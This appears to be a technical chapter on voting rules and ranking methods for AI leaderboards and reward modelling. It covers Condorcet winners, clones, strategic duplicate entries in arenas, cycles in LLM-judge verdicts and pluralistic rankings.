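Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate Kemeny's rule with a method that can handle thousands of items. Each item gets a rating. Kemeny's cost for a judgement is 1 if the losing item has the higher rating and 0 otherwise. A small change in the ratings usually leaves that cost unchanged, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The researchers replace it with a smooth curve:

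cost = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((winner's rating − loser's rating)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how closely the curve resembles a step. With τ = 1, rating the four responses B, C, A and D at 100, 67, 33 and 0 gives a total loss of almost exactly 43, the Kemeny minimum.

The penalty for a judgement never exceeds 1, and this is the main difference from Bradley–Terry. If the losing item is rated 5 points above the winner, the penalty is 0.99 here and 5.01 under Bradley–Terry. At 10 points, the penalties are 1.00 and 10.00. Bradley–Terry therefore avoids ratings that contradict some judgements by a wide margin, even if this means contradicting more judgements overall.

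Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the effect with votes that have the same pattern as the earlier example of five people and three colours. Elo puts red first, as Borda does, although blue is the Condorcet winner. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts blue first. They prove that minimizing the total loss always gives a Condorcet winner the highest allowed rating. However, gradient descent may not reach that minimum, because it can stop at a local minimum. They also tried a version whose loss has no other local minima, but it put red first.

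They tested the method on PrefLib, an archive of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. For the 865 datasets with at most ten items, they could compute the Kemeny ranking for comparison. The method ordered an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs differently from Kemeny, depending on the number of items. The highest average was for six items, and it equals less than one pair out of 15. On datasets of up to 500 items, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of the datasets that had one. Above 500 items, this fell to 56%.

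Another of their tests more closely resembles a leaderboard with missing comparisons. In simulated contests between 20 players, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. Borda and maximal lotteries were among the least accurate methods, especially when contests mostly matched players of similar skill. An equilibrium computed from a sparse matrix may therefore give an inaccurate ranking.

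The advantage over Elo looks smaller on real games. The researchers used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, to predict the results of 3,000 others. Their best version misordered an average of 8.05 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) later compared ranking methods that collect data as they go. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on scores from Atari games.

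### Condorcet winners, unanimity and pooled data

All four rules rank a Condorcet winner first. It wins every pairwise comparison, so it has the highest Copeland score and no defeats for minimax to penalise. Ranked pairs accepts all its victories because it belongs to no cycle. Kemeny puts it first because moving it up always reduces the number of contradicted judgements. Borda can fail to put it first, as the colour example shows.

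Unanimity requires that if every judge prefers X to Y, the ranking puts X above Y. Suppose that every judge has a consistent ranking. Any judge who ranks Y above a third item Z must then also rank X above Z, so X does at least as well as Y against every other item. The rest of the argument depends on the rule:

- Under Borda and Copeland, X has a higher score, because it also beats Y.
- Ranked pairs accepts X over Y, because unanimous majorities have the largest possible margin and can't form a cycle.
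- If a ranking puts Y above X, swapping them contradicts fewer judgements, so it can't be a Kemeny ranking.
- Y gets no weight in a maximal lottery, because X would do better against any lottery that included Y.
- Minimax never puts Y above X but can tie them. If all the judges agree on the order W, X, Y, both X and Y have a worst defeat of 1, against W.

Unanimity can fail if the judges are inconsistent or see different pairs. X might win every comparison with Y but lose to most other items, while Y beats those items. Most rules would then rank Y higher, which is reasonable.

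The rules also differ in whether a response that wins two separate batches of judgements still wins when the batches are merged. Suppose a second batch of twenty judges ranks the same four responses, eleven in the order B, A, C, D and nine in the order A, B, C, D. B is the Condorcet winner in this batch. It also wins the first batch under minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny, and ties for first under Copeland. But in the pooled data A beats B by 21 to 19, C by 27 to 13 and D by 31 to 9, so all four rules choose A. Borda chooses B in each batch and in the pool.

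Lanctot and colleagues call the missing property population consistency. They cite a theorem that no deterministic rule can both have this property and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Maximal lotteries have both properties, but their consistency applies to lotteries, so a lottery that is maximal in both batches is also maximal in the pool. Kemeny has a similar guarantee for whole rankings. If two batches have the same Kemeny ranking, so does the pool, because the number of judgements a ranking contradicts in the pool is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in each batch.

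### When a losing item drops out

Removing D, which loses to every other response, changes the Borda ranking, because C's lead over A becomes a tie. Under the other rules, removing an item that loses to all the rest leaves the order of the others unchanged. Under Copeland, each remaining item loses one win. Minimax is unaffected because no item's worst defeat was against the removed item. Ranked pairs and Kemeny are unaffected because the removed item belongs to no cycle, and the equilibrium is unaffected because the item had no weight in it.

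Removing C, however, changes the winner. With C included, B is first under minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny, and C is third under minimax and second under the other two. Without C, A beats both B and D, so A becomes the Condorcet winner and moves ahead of B, even though no judge has changed their preference between A and B.

When there is a cycle, removing a losing candidate can change the winner under any rule that elects Condorcet winners. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the rule chooses A, removing B makes C the winner. If it chooses B, removing C makes A the winner, and if it chooses C, removing A makes B the winner. On a leaderboard, retiring an old model can therefore change which of two current models ranks higher.

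Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't specific to these rules. His theorem covers any rule that ranks at least three items, ties allowed, and accepts any combination of complete rankings from the judges. If such a rule respects unanimity, and its order for any two items depends only on how the judges order those two, then it must follow one particular judge, whatever the others think. The condition on pairs is demanding because, when three majorities form a cycle, the rule has to overrule one of them, and the judgements on a single pair don't show which. The rules discussed here therefore give up that condition. But the theorem guarantees a failure only for some combinations of judgements. If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, ranking by majority satisfies every condition, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often real judgements produce cycles.

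Lanctot and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition about pairs. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the property here applies to comparisons between lotteries. Whether one lottery beats another depends only on the margins among the items they contain, but these comparisons can form cycles, so they don't produce a ranking.

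### The clone test

Suppose we add three copies of A to the four-response dataset. The judges treat them exactly like A and split evenly between any two copies. C now has 4 × 0.65 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 3.50 expected wins under Borda, while B has 4 × 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.95 = 3.25, so C overtakes B.

| Rule | Original ranking | With three extra copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B, C, A, D | C, B, A, D |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | C, A, B, D |
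| Minimax | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A, D | B, C, A, D |
| Kemeny | B, C, A, D | C, A, B, D |
| Equilibrium payoff | A, B and C tied, then D | A, B and C tied, then D |

Under Borda, the copies help C, which beats A, and hurt B, which loses to A, but they don't help A itself. Under Copeland, a single copy is enough to break the tie in C's favour. The Kemeny ranking changes because ranking B above all four copies of A would reverse four margins of 0.20, a total of 0.80, while ranking C above B reverses only one margin of 0.40. Ranked pairs still accepts B over C before it reaches A over B, however many copies of A there are.

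The equilibrium only splits A's weight of 4/9 among the four copies. If the split is even, each copy gets 1/9, compared with 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C. Sorting by weight would then move A from first place to below B and C, which is another reason to sort by payoff.

Voting theorists usually define clones more broadly, as items that every judge places next to one another. Minimax fails under that definition. Suppose three variants of B beat one another in a circle, each with a share of 2/3, and have B's results against everyone else. Every variant then has a defeat of 0.33, while A's worst defeat is still 0.30, so A takes first place from B.

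In the table below, "shown above" refers to the arguments and examples in the preceding paragraphs.

| Rule | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Respects unanimity | Unaffected by clones | Keeps the order of the rest when an item that loses to all others leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No: colour example | Yes: shown above | No: clone test | No: removing D |
| Copeland | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above | No: clone test | Yes: shown above |
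| Minimax | Yes: shown above | Ties possible: shown above | Exact copies only: variants of B | Yes: shown above |
| Ranked pairs | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above |
| Kemeny | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above | No: clone test | Yes: shown above |
| Maximal lottery | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above | Yes: Lanctot and colleagues | Yes: shown above |

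Bradley–Terry belongs in the same row as Borda whenever the two give the same order. On these four properties alone, ranked pairs is the best choice for anyone who needs a strict ranking. But the table assumes an exact preference matrix, which a real leaderboard never has.

### Several variants in a public arena

Developers can also profit from copies because scores are noisy. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited votes, a copy would then get the same score as the original and change nothing. With a limited number, each copy gets its own votes and therefore its own random error, and the developer benefits from whichever copy scores highest. The higher of two independent estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of five is 1.16 above.

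If ten developers each enter one model of equal quality, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues prove more generally that, in arenas with many models and many votes per pair, an extra copy raises a developer's expected payoff whenever, on some leaderboard the developer cares about, the model has a real chance of coming first and the developer has a real chance of missing first place.

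They estimated the size of the effect with simulations based on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as it stood on 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as true, added copies of one model at a time and generated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer on average.

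A small error moves a model so far because the scores are close together. Hays and colleagues report that the top model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, a gap of 56 Elo points, or about 3 per place. Singh and colleagues had already entered identical copies of models on the real site and found one several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped.

Clone-proof rules such as ranked pairs and maximal lotteries are unaffected by copies whose entries in the matrix are identical. With limited votes, however, the entries differ by chance, so the copy that happened to do better can still rank higher under these rules.

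Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1400 and the second 1410, the second's score drops to 1400. If the first scores higher, nothing changes. The developer's best score is always the first copy's, so the second can help only through its small effect on other models' scores. They prove that any remaining gain from copies shrinks to zero as the number of votes per pair grows.

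The method depends on developers ranking their models correctly. A developer that mistakenly puts a weak model first would lower a strong one's standing. Developers might also misreport deliberately. If a developer's best open-weight model is slightly worse than its closed model, it may rank the open one first, so that an unlucky result for the closed model can't make the open one lose first place on the open-weight leaderboard. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the cap only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, or separately within each leaderboard. The first variant seems safer, because it stops relying on developers' rankings once the votes clearly separate the two models.

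A rule that resists copies can still be vulnerable to other kinds of gaming. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) count how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place, assuming its model then comes first on those tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when mean win rate determined the ranking and 12 when pairwise majorities did. Mean win rate gives the Borda order when no models tie on a task.

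The difference makes sense because winning roughly half of the tasks is enough for a majority, however badly the model does on the others, while an average counts every task. A model that beats half the field on tasks it hasn't trained on would have to train on 22 of the 24 to reach a mean win rate of 0.95. Borda is therefore vulnerable to copies but hard to manipulate by training on the test, so the better choice of rule depends on whether an evaluator expects copies or training on the test.

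### How far the rules differ on real data

When one item is clearly best, the choice of rule rarely affects first place. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the AgentBench scores, and GPT-4, the Condorcet winner, came first under all of them. In their test of eight Atari agents, only A3C changed its position relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth, because it came first in many games but did less well in others.

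How evenly the comparisons are spread seems to matter more. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ranked language models with Elo, Bradley–Terry, win rate and two other methods, then compared the results using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical. In a controlled dataset of 11 models with about 500 comparisons each, the correlations between methods ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. In Chatbot Arena data on 57 models with 954 to 30,416 comparisons each, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

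The Bradley–Terry and win-rate rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in the controlled data, equivalent to about two swaps between neighbours, and 0.91 in the Arena data. This fits the theorem that the two methods give the same order when every pair is compared equally often. The study didn't include Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs or Kemeny.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules, including Copeland and Kemeny. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old, answered questions and ranked one another's answers. The researchers used each rule to combine the six rankings for each question, then compared the results with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena. They conclude that Kemeny is the most effective rule, but their figures for general questions give little reason to prefer it.

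| Rule | Mean Kendall's tau with Arena | Mean Pearson correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Dodgson | 0.370 | 0.313 |
| Kemeny | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Borda | 0.348 | 0.302 |
| Copeland | 0.322 | 0.342 |

Dodgson's rule, which favours items that need the fewest changes to the judges' rankings to become a Condorcet winner, does best on one measure and Kemeny does best on the other. The 0.014 gap in tau between Kemeny and Borda amounts to one extra correct pair in about ten questions. It is small compared with the standard deviation across questions, which is about 0.36 for both rules. The Arena ranking is also an imperfect standard for a single question, since the best model overall won't always write the best answer.

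Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, had a mean tau of −0.237, which looks like a mistake. A rule that starts from the same rankings is unlikely to produce a negative tau, so the program may have read the elimination order backwards.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison and found the most agreement. It applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that had each attempted 30 problems 80 times on each of four mathematics benchmarks. The average tau between a method's ranking and the ranking by accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark, so about six of the 190 pairs of models were in a different order. Between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. The lowest values were between 0.68 and 0.79, or roughly 20 to 30 pairs in a different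 order. They came mainly from a few voting rules, including versions of minimax, and from methods that give more weight to difficult problems.

Much of this agreement follows from how the researchers construct the pairwise results. One model beats another on an attempt if it is right and the other is wrong, and otherwise they tie. The margin between two models therefore equals the difference in their accuracy, and the majorities can't form a cycle. Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny must all return the accuracy order. Minimax would too if it used these margins, so the versions that deviated presumably measured defeats in another way. The study thus provides little evidence about how the rules would differ on judgements of taste.

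When Hariri and colleagues kept one attempt per problem instead of 80, even the best method reached an average tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the full accuracy ranking, depending on the benchmark. On these benchmarks, this reduction in data changed the ranking more than switching between most of the 72 methods did.

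## Cycles and disagreement in real judgements

When one item beats all the others, maximal lotteries choose the same winner as simpler rules such as Copeland, so solving for an equilibrium adds something only when no such item exists. Its value therefore depends on how often real judgements produce a cycle among the strongest items. The available measurements suggest that cycles are fairly common among answers to a single prompt, but rare among models when evaluators pool verdicts from hundreds of prompts.

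A cycle can come from sampling noise, from a single judge whose judgements don't fit any ranking, or from consistent judges who disagree. Collecting more judgements removes only the cycles that come from noise.

### Too few judgements

Suppose that in the long run 55% of judgements favour X over Y, 55% favour Y over Z and 60% favour X over Z. The majorities give the order X, Y, Z, but a small sample can easily show a cycle.

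| Independent judgements per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 21 | 17% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 401 | 0.05% |

When three responses are closely matched and each pair is judged once, the chance of a cycle is almost the same as with coin tosses. Coin tosses give a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. Such a cycle is therefore very weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic. The Chatbot Arena cycle that Lanctot and colleagues found is also weak evidence, because two of its three margins were only two votes.

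These figures hold only if the judgements are independent. Asking a language model the same question again at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, adds almost no information.

### Cycles within one judge

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model's verdicts on one prompt form a cycle. For each of the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers from four sets of three models. Each judge saw every pair in a set twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) made a similar check with two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers.

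| Judge | Answers compared | Share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models of clearly different strength | 3.98% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models of similar strength | 8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval, four sets of models | 20.87–22.86% |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| Coin tosses | Any | 25% |

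All four judges are old. The stronger judge had fewer cycles in both studies, so current judges would probably produce fewer cycles on the same answers. But answers from current models may be harder to tell apart, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate doubled when the three models were of similar strength. The AlpacaEval rates also include cycles in which all three preferences are barely above one half, and these matter much less than cycles of clear preferences.

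Even a low rate of cyclic triples affects many prompts. Four answers to a prompt form four triples, of which at most two can be cycles if there are no ties. If 5% of triples are cycles, between 10% and 20% of four-answer sets contain at least one. Some of these sets still have a Condorcet winner, because the fourth answer can beat all three answers in the cycle.

#### Position bias

Position bias can create a cycle even if the judge is otherwise consistent. Suppose a judge's log-odds favour X over Y by 0.3, Y over Z by 0.3 and X over Z by 0.6, and whichever answer comes first gains 0.4. If Z comes first in both of its comparisons and Y comes first against X, then Z beats Y by 0.1 and Y beats X by 0.1, but X still beats Z by 0.2. Averaging the log-odds from both presentation orders restores the ranking X, Y, Z.

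Xu and colleagues found that judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave 17–44% fewer cycles for GPT-4-Turbo than judging it in one random order, but slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places. Averaging two opposite preferences gives a value close to one half, so which answer wins is nearly arbitrary. That would explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is so close to that of coin tosses.

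Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the answers were swapped. This may be because it compares different pairs on different criteria. A judge who considers accuracy, tone and brevity, and picks whichever answer wins on two of them, can produce Condorcet's cycle without any other judges, with the criteria in place of the three voters. Such a judge would repeat the same cycle every time.

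Better prompting helped little. A checklist of criteria made cycles slightly rarer. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse.

#### Pooling over prompts

Xu and colleagues also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions for 20 models. None of the 1,140 triples of models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once, in a random order. The contradictions on single prompts apparently differed from prompt to prompt and mostly cancelled out in the average. Without cycles or exact ties, one model beats all the others, and Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny give the same ranking.

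The choice of opponents mattered much more. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline model, which amounts to a Borda score with all the weight on one opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs instead raised Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, with a correction for answer length in both cases. This is a small improvement, equivalent to putting about four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena.

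### Can one score per item explain the verdicts?

Even without cycles, the win rates may not fit a single score per item. Suppose that in each comparison a judge adds random noise to both items' scores and picks the higher total, and that the noise has the same distribution for every item. If X then beats Y and Y beats Z, X's share against Z must be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. If the shares are 0.70 for X over Y, 0.70 for Y over Z and 0.60 for X over Z, the last is 0.10 too low, even though the majorities form no cycle. In the four-response example, the shares for A over B and B over C are 0.60 and 0.70, so A's share against C would have to be at least 0.70, but it is 0.35.

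Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model chose repeatedly between items from four sets of 50:

- jokes, where it picked the funnier one
- people in the path of a self-driving car, from the Moral Machine experiment, where it picked the one to sacrifice
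- American cities, where it picked the one with more inhabitants
- radioactive isotopes, where it picked the one with the longer half-life.

Each set has 1,225 pairs, and every pair appeared in both orders under four wordings of the instructions. The researchers computed the average shortfall over all triples. They then simulated 1,000 datasets in which win rates depended only on the difference between two items' Borda scores, to see how large a shortfall sampling noise alone would produce. The shortfall in the real data was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task.

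They repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, and the excess persisted, though its size varied widely. The median excess was 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine items, a substantial departure from a single score. It was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where a single score works almost perfectly. With this many judgements, even a negligible departure can be statistically significant.

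Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with noise can explain the results. That is probably right for the large effects, but the test is less general than the conclusion. Suppose 48 items have Bradley–Terry scores close to 0 and two others have scores of 5 and 7. The two strong items almost always beat the other 48, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.02, yet the stronger one beats the other 88% of the time. Two of the weaker items with the same difference in Borda scores would split about 52 to 48. A model with a single score per item allows both results, but the simulated datasets don't allow for this difference.

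Position bias could also still create cycles despite the control for order, as it does for X, Y and Z above, because within each subset the item with the lower number either always came first or always came second. In the full data, both orders appear equally often, so a constant bias cancels out, but those data mix the four wordings. The wordings differ only slightly, so they seem unlikely to account for the larger effects.

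The researchers also fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to each model's choices, with each answer coming from one ordering drawn at random. This applies Condorcet's explanation within a single model. In most cases, the mixture predicted results for unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine items and half-lives. The researchers suggest that language models contain a "parliament of thoughts" because they learn from many people with different values.

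The factual tasks cast doubt on this as a general explanation. Four of the seven models also needed several orderings for city populations, where values play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in another. These look like persistent errors about particular items. The researchers accept this reading for factual tasks and note that noise correlated between comparisons could produce similar patterns. So even when a mixture describes a judge's inconsistency well, the judge may not hold several sets of values.

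### Cycles from disagreement between people

Disagreement between people is easier to establish. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, 59% of comparisons came from an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% from one that favours law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and 15% from a third. The fit does not show how often the human majorities formed cycles.

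Liu and colleagues cite Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 study, which found a cycle in a poll of Danish voters about candidates for prime minister. A 2014 review by Ad van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. That rate may be too high because researchers are more likely to publish an election with a cycle than one without. It also may not apply to judgements of language model responses, because elections usually have few candidates, who differ in ways that voters know well.

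Readers can disagree without their majority preferences forming a cycle. Suppose they differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers whichever answer is closest to their ideal length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such readers, the majority preferences never form a cycle, however much the ideal lengths vary. Cycles require disagreements that don't fit on a single scale, as when some readers care most about accuracy, others about tone and others about brevity.

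#### The theorem that cycles become almost certain

Liu and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by treating judges' rankings as random. If at least three judges rank n responses independently, and every order is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For three judges, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

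The theorem doesn't give the values of the constants, but we can calculate some cases directly. With very many judges and all orders equally likely, there is no Condorcet winner 9% of the time for three responses, 18% for four and 49% for ten.

Equally likely orders would mean that judges see no difference in quality, so the researchers extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A judge picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each next response the same way from those that remain. Better responses have larger weights and tend to rank higher. Cycles still become almost certain as n grows, provided the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

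This extension shows less about human disagreement than it seems to, because its cycles are sampling noise. Under the Luce model, a judge prefers i to j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights all differ, the majorities in the whole population therefore contain no cycle, and a reward model could match every one of them. The cycles arise because a small panel of judges doesn't represent the population accurately, and the constants in this version of the theorem depend on the number of judges.

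For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three judges produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, but a panel of 101 does so less than once in a thousand. With equal weights, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three judges towards 8.8% for a very large panel, because no pair has a true majority preference for a larger panel to detect. As the number of responses grows while their weights stay within fixed limits, many pairs have nearly equal weights, and a panel of fixed size gets the majority preference wrong for some of them.

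Real judgements also don't look like random orders. If the 20 models in AlpacaEval had been ranked at random on each instruction, about 100 of the 1,140 triples would have formed cycles, but none did. AlpacaEval compares very different models, though. A developer who samples many answers from one model gets answers of similar quality and often asks only a few people to judge them. These conditions are much closer to what the theorem assumes.

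The independence assumption is a less serious problem than the assumed distribution of rankings. Two people drawn at random from a population are independent even if the population contains groups with opposite tastes. But a single set of Luce weights may describe the rankings in such a population badly, and the rate of cycles could be higher or lower than the model predicts. Black's readers never produce a cycle, while three equal groups with Condorcet's three orders produce one almost every time in a large sample. Several verdicts from one language model, however, share that model's biases, so they are not independent in any useful sense.

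Under the theorem, a single cycle anywhere in the list also counts as a failure. A reward model may still be useful for finding good responses even if its ranking of 1,000 responses conflicts with a few narrow majorities in the middle. For choosing a response, the probability that no response beats all the others matters more than the probability that a cycle exists.

### What a pooled matrix hides

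Serious disagreement can exist without any cycle. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two populations that rank six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of users have the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% have exactly the reverse. The second population has ten equal groups:

| Group | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, f, d, e |
| 2 | c, b, d, f, e, a |
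| 3 | c, d, a, f, b, e |
| 4 | a, e, b, f, d, c |
| 5 | b, e, d, f, a, c |
| 6 | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| 7 | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| 8 | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| 9 | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| 10 | a, c, d, f, e, b |

In both populations, each model beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the two preference matrices are identical. Borda, Bradley–Terry, Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny all return the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, and the maximal lottery always picks a.

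In the first population, 40% of users rank model f first and like a, b and c least, while everyone else ranks f last. In the second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three models serve everyone well, and everyone ranks f fourth. No rule that uses only the preference matrix can distinguish a model that divides people from one that everyone finds mediocre.

Asking each user about two pairs would distinguish these populations. Among users who prefer f to a, everyone in the first population also prefers f to b, and no one in the second does. The matrix loses this information because it doesn't record which judgements came from the same person. Leaderboard operators can therefore learn more from the same number of votes by keeping anonymous user identifiers and asking each person for several comparisons.

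#### Rankings that represent minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues use a criterion called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k models on the list. In the first population, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The list a, b, f passes because no user prefers another model to all three. In the second population, a, b, c passes. The two populations therefore have different best top threes, even though they have the same matrix.

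The proposed algorithm asks each user a series of questions, choosing later ones based on earlier answers. The number of questions per user grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of models in the list. The algorithm guarantees that at most about 16/k of users prefer a model outside the list. This bound exceeds 100% for lists of fewer than 16 models, so it guarantees nothing for them. For a full ranking, the best version of the guarantee is about four times weaker.

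The algorithms did better in simulations. The researchers took the top 20 models on LMArena and computed a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They generated users whose rankings varied randomly around the ranking for one category. The overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models when users' rankings varied little, for the top five alone when they varied moderately, and not at all when they varied a lot. The new algorithms satisfied local stability for every list length.

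This suggests that the standard ranking represented the simulated users fairly well, except at one or two list lengths. The simulation can't show how well the ranking represents real users, because it assumes that users differ mainly by type of prompt, and people who ask the same kind of question may also want different things. The method also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of the models, although a person may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

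#### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the general problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data used to train the reward model. It can be the judge's identity, mood or goal, or the criterion the judge applied. If some annotators choose the more helpful answer and others choose the safer one, a dataset that omits the criterion mixes the two kinds of judgement. As explained above, a Bradley–Terry reward then tends to follow the Borda score of the mixture.

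They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement. This can help when the pairwise results contain signs of hidden context. It can't distinguish the two populations above, because their unlinked comparisons are the same, and a method trained only on those has no other data to use.

Pairwise data also don't record how strongly each judge feels. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example in which a model can't distinguish three queries, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The values below follow the pattern of that example.

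| Query | Value of strategy A | Value of strategy B | Value of strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

C has by far the highest total, but it is not the best strategy for any query. A gets 4 Borda points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. A also beats each of the others on two queries out of three, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery picks it too. Switching from Borda to Nash would therefore not change the result. To pick C, a rule would need ratings, or some other measure of how much better one answer is than another.

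Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any method that learns only from comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free data. In the worst case, the best achievable model is better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof constructs the least favourable values possible, so it doesn't estimate the loss in practice.

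### Robust lotteries

When evaluators know which group each judge belongs to, they can keep a separate matrix for each group. Khalaf and colleagues did this with LMArena votes, grouped by prompt language. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two different groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would have opposite majorities. For the five most disputed pairs, this probability was 42–47%. Non-English groups, for example, favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although the Claude model was stronger overall. These are the extreme cases among many pairs, and small groups have few votes, so some of the reversals may be noise.

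The maximal lottery for the pooled votes, which consists of a single model, shows none of this disagreement.

In the robust lottery described earlier, a setting ρ controls how far the mix of groups may change. If English prompts make up 60% of the data and ρ is 0.1, the lottery accounts for any English share between 50% and 70%, along with similar changes in the other groups. With ρ at 0, it is the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ at 1, it covers any mix, including a single group.

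As ρ increased, the win rate on held-out votes rose for the worst-off language group and fell slightly for the best-served groups. At the highest setting, the four models in the lottery were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The same trade-off appeared in HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic groups.

Choosing ρ is partly a judgement about fairness, but Khalaf and colleagues also derive a value that covers random error in the measured mix of groups. With 10,000 votes, ten groups and 95% confidence, that value is about 0.06. The calculation assumes each group's preferences are known exactly, which is unrealistic for languages with few votes.

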